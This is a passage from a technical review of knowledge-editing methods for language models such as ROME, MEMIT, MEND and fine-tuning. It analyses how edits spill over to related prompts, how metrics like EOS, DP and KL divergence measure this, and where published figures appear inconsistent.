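The choice between equality (ROME) and least squares (MEMIT) made almost no difference on the two GPT models and at most 2.5 points on Llama 2. Spreading the edit over several layers caused a larger drop on Llama 2, of 7.6 points for ROME and 6.1 for MEMIT. The choice of fit mattered more for reworded prompts on Llama 2, where MEMIT's one-layer lead was 57.8 points, compared with 68.7 for ROME. Gupta and colleagues suggest that enforcing equality usually helps little because the key is an average over random contexts, so it only approximates the key that a real prompt produces.

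AlphaEdit is further evidence against the simple explanation. It also uses least squares, yet the new facts it added to GPT-2 XL were as probable as those EMMET added.

EMMET and MEMIT also make similar updates, even though EMMET uses an equality constraint and MEMIT uses least squares. EMMET adds 0.1 to the diagonal of a matrix that it inverts, to keep the calculation numerically stable. Algebraically, this makes its update the same as MEMIT's with one tenth of the preservation weight. This explains why, in the same paper, both methods reach the same best score but EMMET needs a larger preservation weight to get there.

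MEMIT's lower confidence is therefore more likely to come from its settings than from least squares itself. These settings include λ, the number of layers, and a cap on how far the search may move the model's internal state. The MEMIT paper sets the cap at 0.75 times the state's original length for GPT-J and 0.3 times for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For a LLaMA model, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) sets the cap at 0.9 times the original length, and λ at 4,000 instead of 15,000. A search that hits its cap early may never reach 0.95. The comparison that found the lower confidence doesn't separate the effects of these settings.

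Less forceful edits may have advantages when many are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when GPT-J received CounterFact edits one at a time, MEMIT's edits succeeded less often than ROME's, but the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

### One fact and no counterexamples

The loss explains why the answer's probability rises after the editing prompt. Whether it also rises after other prompts depends on what else the editor trains on, and ROME trains on very little else. Each random text is followed by the same prompt and the same answer. The only other prompt about the subject is "Microsoft is a". ROME doesn't train on prompts like "Microsoft was founded in the year", to which "Steve Jobs" would be a wrong answer.

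Two different vectors could therefore achieve almost the same loss. One might produce "Steve Jobs" only when the prompt asks for the founder, while the other might produce it after nearly any mention of Microsoft except "Microsoft is a". The training examples do hardly anything to steer the search towards the first. Zhang and colleagues explain spillover in a similar way. With so few examples, they argue, the model learns a direct link from the words of the prompt to o*, and this link then operates wherever some of those words appear.

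They tested three ways of adding examples to MEMIT edits. Making many edits at once made the results very slightly worse. They think this probably didn't help because the facts are independent, so a thousand edits about other companies still leave Microsoft with only its own few examples. Adding paraphrases such as "Microsoft was established by" improved the answers to reworded questions but worsened every other result. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", reduced the problem on all four kinds of question they used to detect it.

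These results suggest that the kind of training example matters more than the number. A paraphrase again trains the model to produce "Steve Jobs" when the prompt mentions Microsoft, whereas the sentence about Redmond trains it to produce something else. "Too few samples" is an incomplete diagnosis because an editor could train on hundreds of paraphrases without including a single question about Microsoft for which o* is wrong.

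### Growing weights after many edits

High confidence requires large differences between logits. Each time the probability left for other answers shrinks by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the log-odds have to grow by about 2.3 to 2.4. The edited layer can produce larger outputs as one way to create these differences.

Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the edited matrices grow during sequential editing. They made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8, and tracked each matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size. The norm rose with every update, reaching more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

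A transformer adds the outputs of its layers together, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the sum. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from each, but if one becomes ten times longer, the sum lies within 6 degrees of it. Gupta and colleagues prove the general case and call the effect "importance hacking". According to them, the edited layers produce the new answer because their outputs outweigh those of the other layers, including layers that carry information needed for other tasks.

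They measured the size of each component's output on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. Layer 8's MLP accounted for 1 percent of the total in the unedited model, 7 percent after AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent after MEMIT. Together, the layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85 percent of the total, so they clearly dominate it. AlphaEdit's 7 percent is a large increase for one layer, but it is far from the limiting case in the proof.

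This growth could be a side effect of accumulating updates rather than a shortcut that makes edits succeed. Adding updates to a matrix tends to increase its norm even when the updates are unrelated. If AlphaEdit's 100 updates were unrelated to the original matrix and to each other, each would need to be only about 17 percent of the original matrix's size to double the norm. MEMIT's tenfold growth is harder to explain this way, since each update would have to be about as large as the original matrix.

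The editing scores also suggest that greater weight growth doesn't simply make edits more successful. After the 10,000 edits, MEMIT's new facts were more probable than the old ones in only 50 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for AlphaEdit, whose matrices had grown much less. Adding a penalty on weight changes raised MEMIT's score to 86 percent. In long sequences, at least, unchecked growth seems to destroy earlier edits more than it strengthens them.

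Norm growth is also too slow to explain why edited facts get inflated probabilities. After a single ROME edit, the model gives the new fact a probability of about 98 percent, before any growth has accumulated, and ROME's stopping threshold is enough to explain a probability that high. Norm growth may help explain why heavily edited models get worse at unrelated tasks.

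## How unwanted effects of an edit are measured

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are the most common test for an edit's side effects, but they never mention the edited subject, so other researchers have written prompts more closely related to the edit.

### CounterFact's neighborhood prompts

Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates for each relation. For each edit, they searched Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the old object, put those subjects into the templates, and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Its neighborhood prompts include "The native language of Montesquieu is", which the edited model should still complete with "French". For the Microsoft edit, the neighbors would be other companies that Bill Gates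 founded, such as Corbis, but not Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded.

The team chose close neighbors because they expected subjects that share a fact to have similar representations inside the model, which would make them more vulnerable to an edit of one of them. The formula for ROME's weight change shows why similarity matters. For any key k, the output of the edited matrix changes by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

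where C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The fraction is 1 for the key of "Microsoft", which therefore gets the whole change, and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. "Corbis" gets more or less of the change depending on how much its key resembles Microsoft's.

The formula also shows why the test misses unwanted changes to other answers about Microsoft. No neighborhood prompt contains the word "Microsoft", so none produces the key that ROME rewrote. A model could answer "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft and still get a perfect score on these prompts.

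Because the neighbors share the old object, the test always compares the same two names, Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. An edited model may get Corbis wrong because the edit made "Steve Jobs" more probable or because it made "Bill Gates" less probable, and comparing the two names doesn't show which was the cause.

### Prompts closer to the edit

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes early tests that mention the edited subject. Zhang and colleagues later combined four types of prompt in EVOKE (Evaluation of Editing Overfit in Knowledge Editing), a benchmark for detecting spillover. Papers use different names for these types.

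| Type of prompt | Example | Name in EVOKE | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject overlap | When was Microsoft founded? | Subject Specificity | Relation Specificity (Cohen and colleagues), Relation task (Wang and colleagues), Other Attribution (Yao and colleagues) |
| Relation overlap | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Relation Specificity | Neighborhood (Meng and colleagues), for subjects that share the old object |
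| Edited fact in front | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Prefix Distraction | CounterFact+ (Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues), Distract Neighborhood (Wang and colleagues) |
| Multi-step | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Multi-hop Reasoning | Compositionality (Cohen and colleagues), One-hop (Yao and colleagues) |

"Relation Specificity" is the most confusing name, because RippleEdits uses it for subject overlap and EVOKE for relation overlap.

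Whoever writes a subject-overlap question has to decide which of the subject's other facts the edit should leave alone. For 804 CounterFact edits, Yao and colleagues picked an unrelated Wikidata relation at random and had GPT-4 turn it into a question. After an edit that makes the basketball player Grant Hill a soccer player, for example, they ask which country Hill represents. It isn't always clear which facts are unrelated to an edit. If an edit changes Carl Bosch's citizenship from Germany to Canada, it might be reasonable to infer that he was born in Canada, so Wang and colleagues don't count a changed birthplace as damage, though they would count a changed gender. They used GPT-4 to remove related questions from their data set of 1,683 edits.

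Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that after a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make GPT-2 Medium complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". This failure led them to build CounterFact+, which puts the edited sentence before each neighborhood prompt. In the Darrieux record, the prompt first states that the actress's mother tongue is English, and the model then has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The prompt now contains the edited subject, but it also contains the edit target, which even an unedited model may copy. The results therefore mean little unless researchers also run the unedited model on the same prompts.

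To create multi-step questions, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 recall a fact about the edit's new object and then write a question that leads to that fact through the edited subject. If an edit makes Google the developer of Windows 10, the question is "Who is the CEO of the company that develops the Windows 10 operating system?" and the answer is Sundar Pichai. They kept a question only if the unedited models ranked the recalled fact among their top ten predictions, and people then checked the results. This produced 1,031 questions for CounterFact edits. Zhang and colleagues call this data set CounterFactPlus, which is easily confused with CounterFact+.

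Some questions of this kind may not work as intended. In one of the four examples that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 to imitate, an edit changes the field of the physician Armand Trousseau to jazz, and the question asks whom the members of his college band were fans of. The expected answer is Miles Davis, which doesn't follow from the edit. The edit target, "jazz", would be a sensible reply, so a high probability for it wouldn't be evidence of spillover.

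### How EVOKE combines them

EVOKE contains 1,489 edits from CounterFact and the part of RippleEdits that covers well-known subjects. It has 10,310 relation-overlap prompts, another 10,310 that begin with the edited fact, 822 multi-step questions and 458 subject-overlap questions.

The relation-overlap prompts come from CounterFact's neighborhood data. Zhang and colleagues explain this type with the Amazon question, but their sample record follows CounterFact's stricter rule. The record changes Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia and then tests the prompt "Max Mosley originates from", whose answer is also London.

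For the multi-step questions, CounterFactPlus gave only the answers that should hold after an edit, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to supply the answers from before the edit and checked that unedited GPT-J could recall them. They also had GPT-4o reword questions that revealed too much about the kind of answer expected, since an unedited model could sometimes guess the new answer from the wording alone.

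According to the paper, every entry has questions of all four types, but 458 subject-overlap questions can't cover 1,489 edits. The counts suggest that relation overlap and subject overlap are tested on different edits. Ten neighborhood prompts for each of 1,031 edits make 10,310, and the remaining 458 edits match the number of subject-overlap questions. If so, EVOKE tests relation overlap on CounterFact edits and subject overlap on RippleEdits edits, and a difference between the two results could partly reflect the facts involved. However, the sample record for Spike Hughes has all four types, so the split may not be complete.

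### The scores

In the table below, c is the correct answer to the test question and P is the edited model's probability. For most of these questions, c is the same before and after the edit.

| Score | Prompts | Calculation | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood Score (NS) | CounterFact neighbors | Share of prompts with P(c) > P(o*) | Higher |
| Relation Score (RS) | Subject overlap | Share of prompts with P(c) > P(o*) | Higher |
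| Distract Neighborhood Score (DNS) | Edited fact in front | Share of prompts with P(c) > P(o*) | Higher |
| Editing Overfit Score (EOS) | All four EVOKE types | Share of prompts with P(c) > P(o*) | Higher |
| Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) | CounterFact neighbors | Average of P(c) − P(o*) | Higher |
| Direct Probability (DP) | All four EVOKE types | Average of P(o*) | Lower |
| Correct Answer Probability (CAP) | All four EVOKE types | Average of P(c) | Higher |
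| Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) | CounterFact neighbors, with or without the edited fact in front | Average divergence of the edited model's next-token distribution from the original | Lower |

NS, RS, DNS and EOS use different prompts, but all check whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit target. The size of the gap doesn't affect the result, and neither does a third answer that is more probable than both. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can pass this comparison even after its behavior has changed substantially. The paper also describes a version for answers of several tokens, which compares the average likelihood per token so that long names aren't penalized for their length.

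EOS needs a warning, because Zhang and colleagues describe it backwards. Their text calls it the proportion of cases in which the model favors the edit target over the correct answer. Their formula counts the cases in which the correct answer is more probable:

EOS = E[ 1 if P(c) > P(o*), otherwise 0 ]

The formula must be right, because unedited GPT-J scores 94 percent on the multi-step questions while giving the edit target an average probability of only 0.3 percent. The results table also marks higher scores as better, and *REACT* (2025), which tests a later editing method on EVOKE, treats a high EOS as a success. But Zhang and colleagues cite "elevated" EOS values as a sign of overfitting in one place and very low values in another.

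Meng and colleagues define Neighborhood Magnitude as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the edit target, while Wang and colleagues define it as the probability of the correct answer alone. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and the edit target 0.40, the Neighborhood Magnitude is 0.05 by the first definition and 0.45 by the second. Wang and colleagues define Relation Magnitude and Distract Neighborhood Magnitude the same way, so all three of their metrics are equivalent to CAP on the corresponding prompts.

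On multi-step questions, a successful edit changes c, from Harvard to Reed College in the Microsoft example. CAP should therefore rise after the edit, whereas on the other prompts it should stay about the same. Zhang and colleagues add two scores for multi-step questions. Original Answer Probability (OAP) is the average probability of the old answer, and Answer Modify Score (AMS) is the share of questions on which the new answer is more probable than the old one. OAP is high if the model still outputs "Harvard", and DP is high if it outputs "Steve Jobs".

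For NKL, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compare the whole next-token distribution before the edit, P₀, with the one after it, P:

KL = Σ P₀(w) · log( P₀(w) / P(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. They introduced this measure because an edit can also affect words other than o and o*. After the Louvre edit, for instance, GPT-2 Medium gave higher scores to words associated with Rome, such as "Vatican".

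### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and reads the prompt "Microsoft was founded in the year". The correct answer is "1975", and "Steve" stands for the edit target. The table shows invented probabilities before the edit and after each of two ways of making it.

| Next token | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1976 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
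| 1981 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Steve | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

After edit A, CAP has fallen from 0.60 to 0.45, and DP, the probability of a person's name as a founding year, has risen fortyfold, from 0.01 to 0.40. Even so, the model passes the EOS comparison because CAP is still higher than DP, and "1975" still ranks first.

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

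0.60 · log(0.60/0.45) + 0.20 · log(0.20/0.08) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.04) + 0.09 · log(0.09/0.03) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.40)

= 0.173 + 0.183 + 0.092 + 0.099 − 0.037 ≈ 0.51

The last term, for "Steve", is negative. KL divergence weights each token by its original probability, so the inflated token barely affects the sum, and the divergence comes from the tokens that lost probability to it. If the two distributions were swapped, the divergence would be 1.20 and only "Steve" would have a positive term. NKL uses the unswapped order, so it measures how far the model has moved from its old predictions rather than how strongly it now favors o*.

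Edit B causes a different kind of damage, a wrong answer without spillover. The model's top answer is now "1976", the year Steve Jobs co-founded Apple. CAP has fallen from 0.60 to 0.15, and the KL divergence is 0.71, higher than for edit A. But the probability of "Steve" hasn't risen, so DP is still 0.01 and the model easily passes the EOS comparison, by 0.15 to 0.01.

DP is thus the most direct measure of spillover. CAP and KL divergence are also affected by other damage, and neither shows what caused a change. CAP would fall just as far if the lost probability went to another spelling of the right answer, and KL divergence rises with any change, including an improvement.

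Models with the same average DP can behave differently. An average DP of 0.40 could come from a model that behaves as after edit A on every question, with an EOS of 100 percent. It could also come from a model that answers "Steve" with near certainty on four questions in ten and almost never on the other six. If the second model favors the correct answer on those six, its EOS is 60 percent. EOS therefore distinguishes the two models when average DP does not. But EOS alone would not reveal the first model's spillover, because that model gets a perfect score.

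Published NKL values are far smaller than the divergences in this example. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report an average of 0.000033 on CounterFact+. On the same prompts, the probability of the correct answer was on average 0.08 higher than that of o* in the unedited model and 0.38 lower in the edited one. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires an average divergence of at least about 0.1. Their code probably divided each sum by the size of the vocabulary, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2. Multiplying the reported average by that number gives about 1.7. The published values can still rank editors on the same model, but they aren't comparable with KL divergences from other papers.

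## Questions that share the edited subject or relation

The editing prompt "Microsoft was founded by" contains a subject, Microsoft, and a relation, "was founded by". An unrelated question can share either one. After ROME or MEMIT edits the answer to "Steve Jobs", that name appears mainly in answers to other questions about Microsoft and rarely in answers about who founded other companies. After fine-tuning or MEND, it appears in both. Much of this difference comes from which part of the prompt each editor attaches the new answer to.

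### Other questions about the same subject

Zhang and colleagues put EVOKE's 458 subject-overlap questions to three edited models. The table gives the average probability of the edit target, in percent.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.80 | 37.5 (doubtful) | 9.74 |
| FT-L | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| MEND | 10.37 | 12.09 | not reported |
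| ROME | 35.39 | 54.15 | 21.82 |
| MEMIT | 22.68 | 33.45 | 39.09 |

The EOS figures for GPT-J rule out a few very bad cases as the cause of these averages. Converted to question counts, they show that unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the target on 368 of the 458 questions. That number fell to 155 after MEND, 81 after MEMIT and 31 after ROME.

Before editing, GPT-J gave the correct answers an average probability of only 7 percent, so an edit couldn't lower it much. For Llama 2 7B, the average fell from 42 percent to 15 with ROME and 9 with MEMIT. Fine-tuning lowered it to 11 percent but raised the edit target's probability to only 10 percent. Most of the probability lost with fine-tuning must have gone to other continuations, so most of that damage isn't spillover.

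MEND had nearly the opposite effect on GPT-J. The correct answers kept almost all of their average probability (6.80 percent, down from 6.95), but the edit target became more probable than the correct answer on most questions. If the model already gave a correct founding date a low probability, an edit can therefore make "Steve Jobs" more probable than the date without lowering the date's probability much.

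The fine-tuning entry for GPT-J is probably a misprint, so it can't support any conclusion about fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues give the same figures in the version published at ICLR 2025: 37.5 percent for the target, 0.38 percent for the correct answer and an EOS of 61.5 percent. Every other EOS in that column matches a whole number of questions out of 458, but this one doesn't, since 281 questions would make 61.4 percent and 282 would make 61.6. Also, 37.5 percent written as a decimal and rounded to two places is 0.38, the figure given for the correct answer.

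Some of the low figures reflect weak edits, since an edit that barely carries over to rewordings of its own prompt is also less likely to affect other questions. Norm-limited fine-tuning (FT-L) made the new answer more probable than the old one on only 45 percent of reworded questions on GPT-J and 22 percent on Llama 2 7B, compared with 15 percent for either model unedited. On GPT-J, MEND reached 54 percent, MEMIT 95 percent and ROME 99 percent.

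Wang and colleagues found the same problem with another set of edits and more models. The table below gives their Relation Scores, which, like EOS, measure how often the correct answer gets a higher probability than the target. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested PMET, a method related to MEMIT that adjusts attention and MLP outputs together during its search but writes only the MLP part into the weights.

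| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.7 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 15.9 | 43.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |

Every model scored below chance with every editor, since picking one of the two answers at random would score 50. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that, after an edit, places the Eiffel Tower in New York and also gives "New York" as the tower's color.

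Neither ROME nor MEMIT consistently causes less spillover. ROME causes more than MEMIT on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but less on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B, and EVOKE reports the same reversal between GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Larger size doesn't prevent spillover either, at least up to 20 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues also report a lower Relation Score, 17.4, for MEMIT on GPT-J in two other tables. The editing scores beside it are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, including average target probabilities of 96.8 percent on the editing prompt and 62.4 percent on reworded prompts. All of these figures, including the 17.4, therefore probably belong to Llama 3 8B.

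The effect isn't limited to invented facts. Wang and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-J with 2,532 records from zsRE and a collection of recent Wikipedia facts, and the Relation Score fell from 68.2 to 18.8.

### The same relation for other subjects

The editors rank very differently on questions like "Who is the founder of Amazon?" The next table gives the target's average probability, in percent, on EVOKE's 10,310 relation-overlap prompts.

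| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.99 | 56.46 | 23.12 |
| FT-L | 2.91 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| MEND | 11.99 | 13.33 | not reported |
| ROME | 1.01 | 2.51 | 2.09 |
| MEMIT | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.87 |

After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the edit's target a probability of 2.51 percent on these prompts. This is eight times the unedited figure but still small, and the correct answers lost only about a tenth of their probability. After fine-tuning, the correct answers lost two thirds of their probability and remained more likely than the target on only 10 percent of the prompts, down from 84 percent.

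These results agree closely with those that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for GPT-J. On the neighborhood prompts that EVOKE later reused, the unedited model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's target in 83 percent of cases. This fell to 79 percent after ROME, 54 percent after MEND and 10 percent after fine-tuning. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL and then prompted the model about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model called Millikan an astronomer, which is wrong but close. After ROME, the model still wrote about astronomy and astrophysics, but after MEND it wrote that Millikan worked in medicine and studied the immune system.

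EVOKE may use different edits for its two tests, but Wang and colleagues ran both tests on a single set of edits. Across their five models and three editors, the Neighborhood Score, which covers relation overlap, fell by at most 8 points, while the Relation Score fell by at least 48. So for ROME and related editors, the subject's name matters far more than the relation.

### How far ROME's change reaches

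The formula for ROME's weight change accounts for this asymmetry. Let K hold the keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, and let C = KKᵀ. Disturbing the outputs for those keys as little as possible, on the condition that Ŵk* = v*, means minimizing ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², which gives

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) · k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any key k, it produces the change already given for neighboring subjects, with the fraction now called g(k):

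Ŵk − Wk = g(k) · (v* − Wk*), where g(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit can therefore shift the output only along the direction that moves Microsoft's stored value towards "Steve Jobs", and g(k) sets how far it shifts. The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common among ordinary keys, so two names don't count as similar merely because both are names.

The relation helps determine v*, because ROME searches for a value that answers the founder question. But g depends only on the keys, and ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. A left-to-right model computes its activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so its activations at "Microsoft" are the same in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is based in". The key is therefore identical, and the edited matrix adds the same vector in both prompts. A weight change that acts only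 at this token cannot affect one prompt without affecting the other.

MEMIT has the same limitation. For a single edit in one layer, its least-squares solution only multiplies this change by a constant below 1, which weakens the edit by the same factor for every input.

An example with invented numbers shows how the distances matter. Suppose v* − Wk* has length 10. Suppose also that, on every prompt, the log-odds of "Steve Jobs" start at −6, a probability of 0.25 percent, and rise by 1 for each unit of length that the edit adds at the subject's name.

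| Prompt | g | Length of the change | Log-odds after the edit | Probability of "Steve Jobs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft was founded by | 1 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Microsoft is based in | 1 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Amazon was founded by | 0.05 | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.4% |

The question "When was Microsoft founded?" has a g of 0.9 because the words "When was" come before the name and alter the key slightly. Many real test prompts put the whole relation before the name, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes is" or "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model has then already read the relation when it reaches the name, so the key could in principle reflect it. ROME counteracts this by averaging k* over random contexts, which favors what the subject's key has in common across them.

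In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared the keys for one fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.88 and 0.92. For different subjects, the average was 0.04. These figures are close to the 0.9 and 0.05 in the example, but they aren't values of g, because cosine similarity leaves out C⁻¹.

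Including C⁻¹ seems to magnify small differences between keys. When Liu and colleagues changed the form of the prompt, the edit's contribution to the layer's output shifted by an average length of 26.1. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which removes the discounting, reduced this to 17.4. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) measures similarity with C⁻¹ included and reports that it drops drastically after each of three kinds of alteration to the original edit. The true g for a reworded question may therefore be well below 0.9.

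Even so, enough of the change usually gets through. On GPT-J, ROME's new answer beat the old one on 99 percent of the reworded questions in EVOKE, which couldn't happen if rewording reduced g to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues offer a possible reason. When they edited one fact about a subject, they could add random noise with an average length of about 93 to v* and still get the target on the editing prompt at least 90 percent of the time. A value that tolerates this much noise can lose part of its length and still produce "Steve Jobs". This helps with paraphrases, where that answer is right, but does harm on other questions about Microsoft.

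The example's g of 0.05 is also too low for some other subjects. According to *Keys to Robust Edits*, the keys for Michael Jordan closely resemble those for a text about Kobe. A pair like this would have a much higher g, so an edit to one player could carry over to the other, even though it shouldn't. An average such as ROME's 2.51 percent on relation overlap may therefore combine many subjects that the edit hardly affects with a few that it changes substantially.

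### Why fine-tuning and MEND spill along both routes

After fine-tuning or MEND, the new answer also appears in response to questions that share either the subject or the relation with the edited fact. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because these methods map the whole prompt to the new answer, whereas ROME and MEMIT work on the representation of the subject. They don't test this explanation separately, but the form of the gradient supports it.

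Consider a weight matrix that receives the input kᵢ at token i of the editing prompt. Let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. The gradient with respect to the weights is the sum of δᵢkᵢᵀ over all the tokens. One fine-tuning step of size η subtracts η times this sum, so the output for any other input k changes by

−η Σ δᵢ (kᵢᵀk)

The change from plain fine-tuning has the same structure as ROME's, a key paired with a direction, but it has one term for every token in the prompt. "Microsoft is based in" produces the same input at "Microsoft" as the editing prompt did, so it triggers that token's term. "Amazon was founded by" triggers the terms for "was", "founded" and "by", because its inputs at those tokens resemble the ones from the editing prompt. Plain fine-tuning also lacks ROME's factor of C⁻¹, which discounts what most inputs share.

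MEND starts from the same sum. Its auxiliary networks transform the two factors in each term and then add the terms up again, so the result still draws on every token. The networks are also trained on unrelated inputs, but if those are random text or random questions, few of them will differ from the edited prompt only in the subject.

The gradient may also explain why fine-tuning affects questions that share the relation more than questions that share the subject on GPT-2 XL (12 against 3 percent) and Llama 2 7B (23 against 10 percent). In "Amazon was founded by", the words shared with the edited prompt include the last one, where the model predicts the answer. In "Microsoft is based in", the shared word comes earlier, and later layers have to move its altered output to the end of the prompt. The edit's target is also the right kind of answer to a question about Amazon's founder, so the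 model is less likely to rank it low.

MEND's results in EVOKE were moderate partly because its edits transferred poorly to new wordings. When Wang and colleagues also edited GPT-J with MEND, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 92 percent of reworded prompts, but the correct answer was more probable than the new one on only 24 percent of subject-overlap questions and 12 percent of neighborhood prompts. Meng and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on GPT-2 XL. With its standard training, MEND succeeded on 65 percent of reworded prompts and scored 38 on neighborhood prompts. After training on CounterFact, it succeeded on 97 percent and scored 5.5. ROME succeeded on 96 percent of reworded prompts and scored 75 on neighborhood prompts, close to the unedited model's 78.

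In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues applied the update at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. When they took the key from an earlier or later token, the edit generalized poorly, changed neighboring facts, or did both. The formula predicts this, because a key from a word like "by" would match prompts about any company's founder.

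### Edits to the name of a picture

Models that read both images and text allow a further test of this explanation, because a picture and a written name can refer to the same person. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) edited the names that such models give to pictures. In one example, the model identifies a picture as Joe Biden, and the edit makes it answer "Donald Trump". When asked for Biden's full name in text alone, edited models often also answered "Donald Trump".

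On LLaVA-1.5, the score for this confusion rose from 26 percent to 99 percent after fine-tuning and 97 percent after MEND. On MiniGPT-4, it rose from 32 percent to 70 percent after fine-tuning and 94 percent after MEND. The unedited scores are suspiciously high, since a working model wouldn't misname in this way a quarter of the people it can identify. The measure may count partly matching names as matches, which would make the increases more informative than the scores themselves.

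Wu and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on recognizing the person in the picture, such as which university the person had attended. After MEND, LLaVA gave the old person's details 92 percent of the time, as often as before. They conclude that the model still recognizes Biden and has merely attached Trump's name to him. The edit was supposed to change which person the model links to the picture, but it changed a fact about Biden instead, and written questions about him then retrieve that fact too.

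Editing a shallow layer caused much less confusion than editing a deep one. Fine-tuning a shallow layer of LLaVA's language model gave a confusion score of 45 percent, compared with 99 percent for a deep layer. Both edits succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the original question. With MEND, the confusion scores were 60 percent for the shallow layer and 97 percent for the deep one. Shallow edits also reduced confusion on MiniGPT-4, but they succeeded less often there, at 82 percent with fine-tuning and 87 percent with MEND.

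Wu and colleagues think that shallow layers are still processing the picture into a recognizable person, while in deeper layers a picture of Biden and his written name have nearly the same representation. The explanation based on g(k) applies here too, because inputs with similar representations at the edited layer receive the same change. Wu and colleagues infer where the representations merge from how confusion rises with depth, which is weaker evidence than comparing the keys directly.

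Editing outside the language model still had side effects. When the team fine-tuned only the parts of LLaVA that process images, confusion stayed at the unedited model's 26 percent, because questions without a picture never pass through those parts. But the model's answers about similar-looking pictures of other things matched its answers from before the edit only 19 percent of the time.

Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because IKE, which works only through the prompt, also raised LLaVA's confusion score, to 67 percent. A model can evidently mix up two people after reading text that links them, and formulas for weight changes don't account for that mistake.

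### How later layers use the changed value

The worked example assumed that the model turns the edited vector into "Steve Jobs" equally well whatever the question, which would give the target a probability of 95 to 98 percent on any question about Microsoft. After ROME edits, the target's average probability in EVOKE was 54 percent on GPT-J, 35 percent on GPT-2 XL and 22 percent on Llama 2 7B. Some of the shortfall may come from values of g below 0.9. But reworded questions face the same difficulty, and edits still succeed on more than 93 percent of them on all three models, although success there only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. The rest of the shortfall presumably arises in later layers, which combine the subject's vector with the relation.

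Meng and colleagues propose that middle-layer MLPs recall information about the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the last token. The last token comes after the relation, so the model can still take different information from the same subject's vector depending on the question. Unedited models evidently do this routinely, since a company's name has to support answers about its founder, headquarters and founding date.

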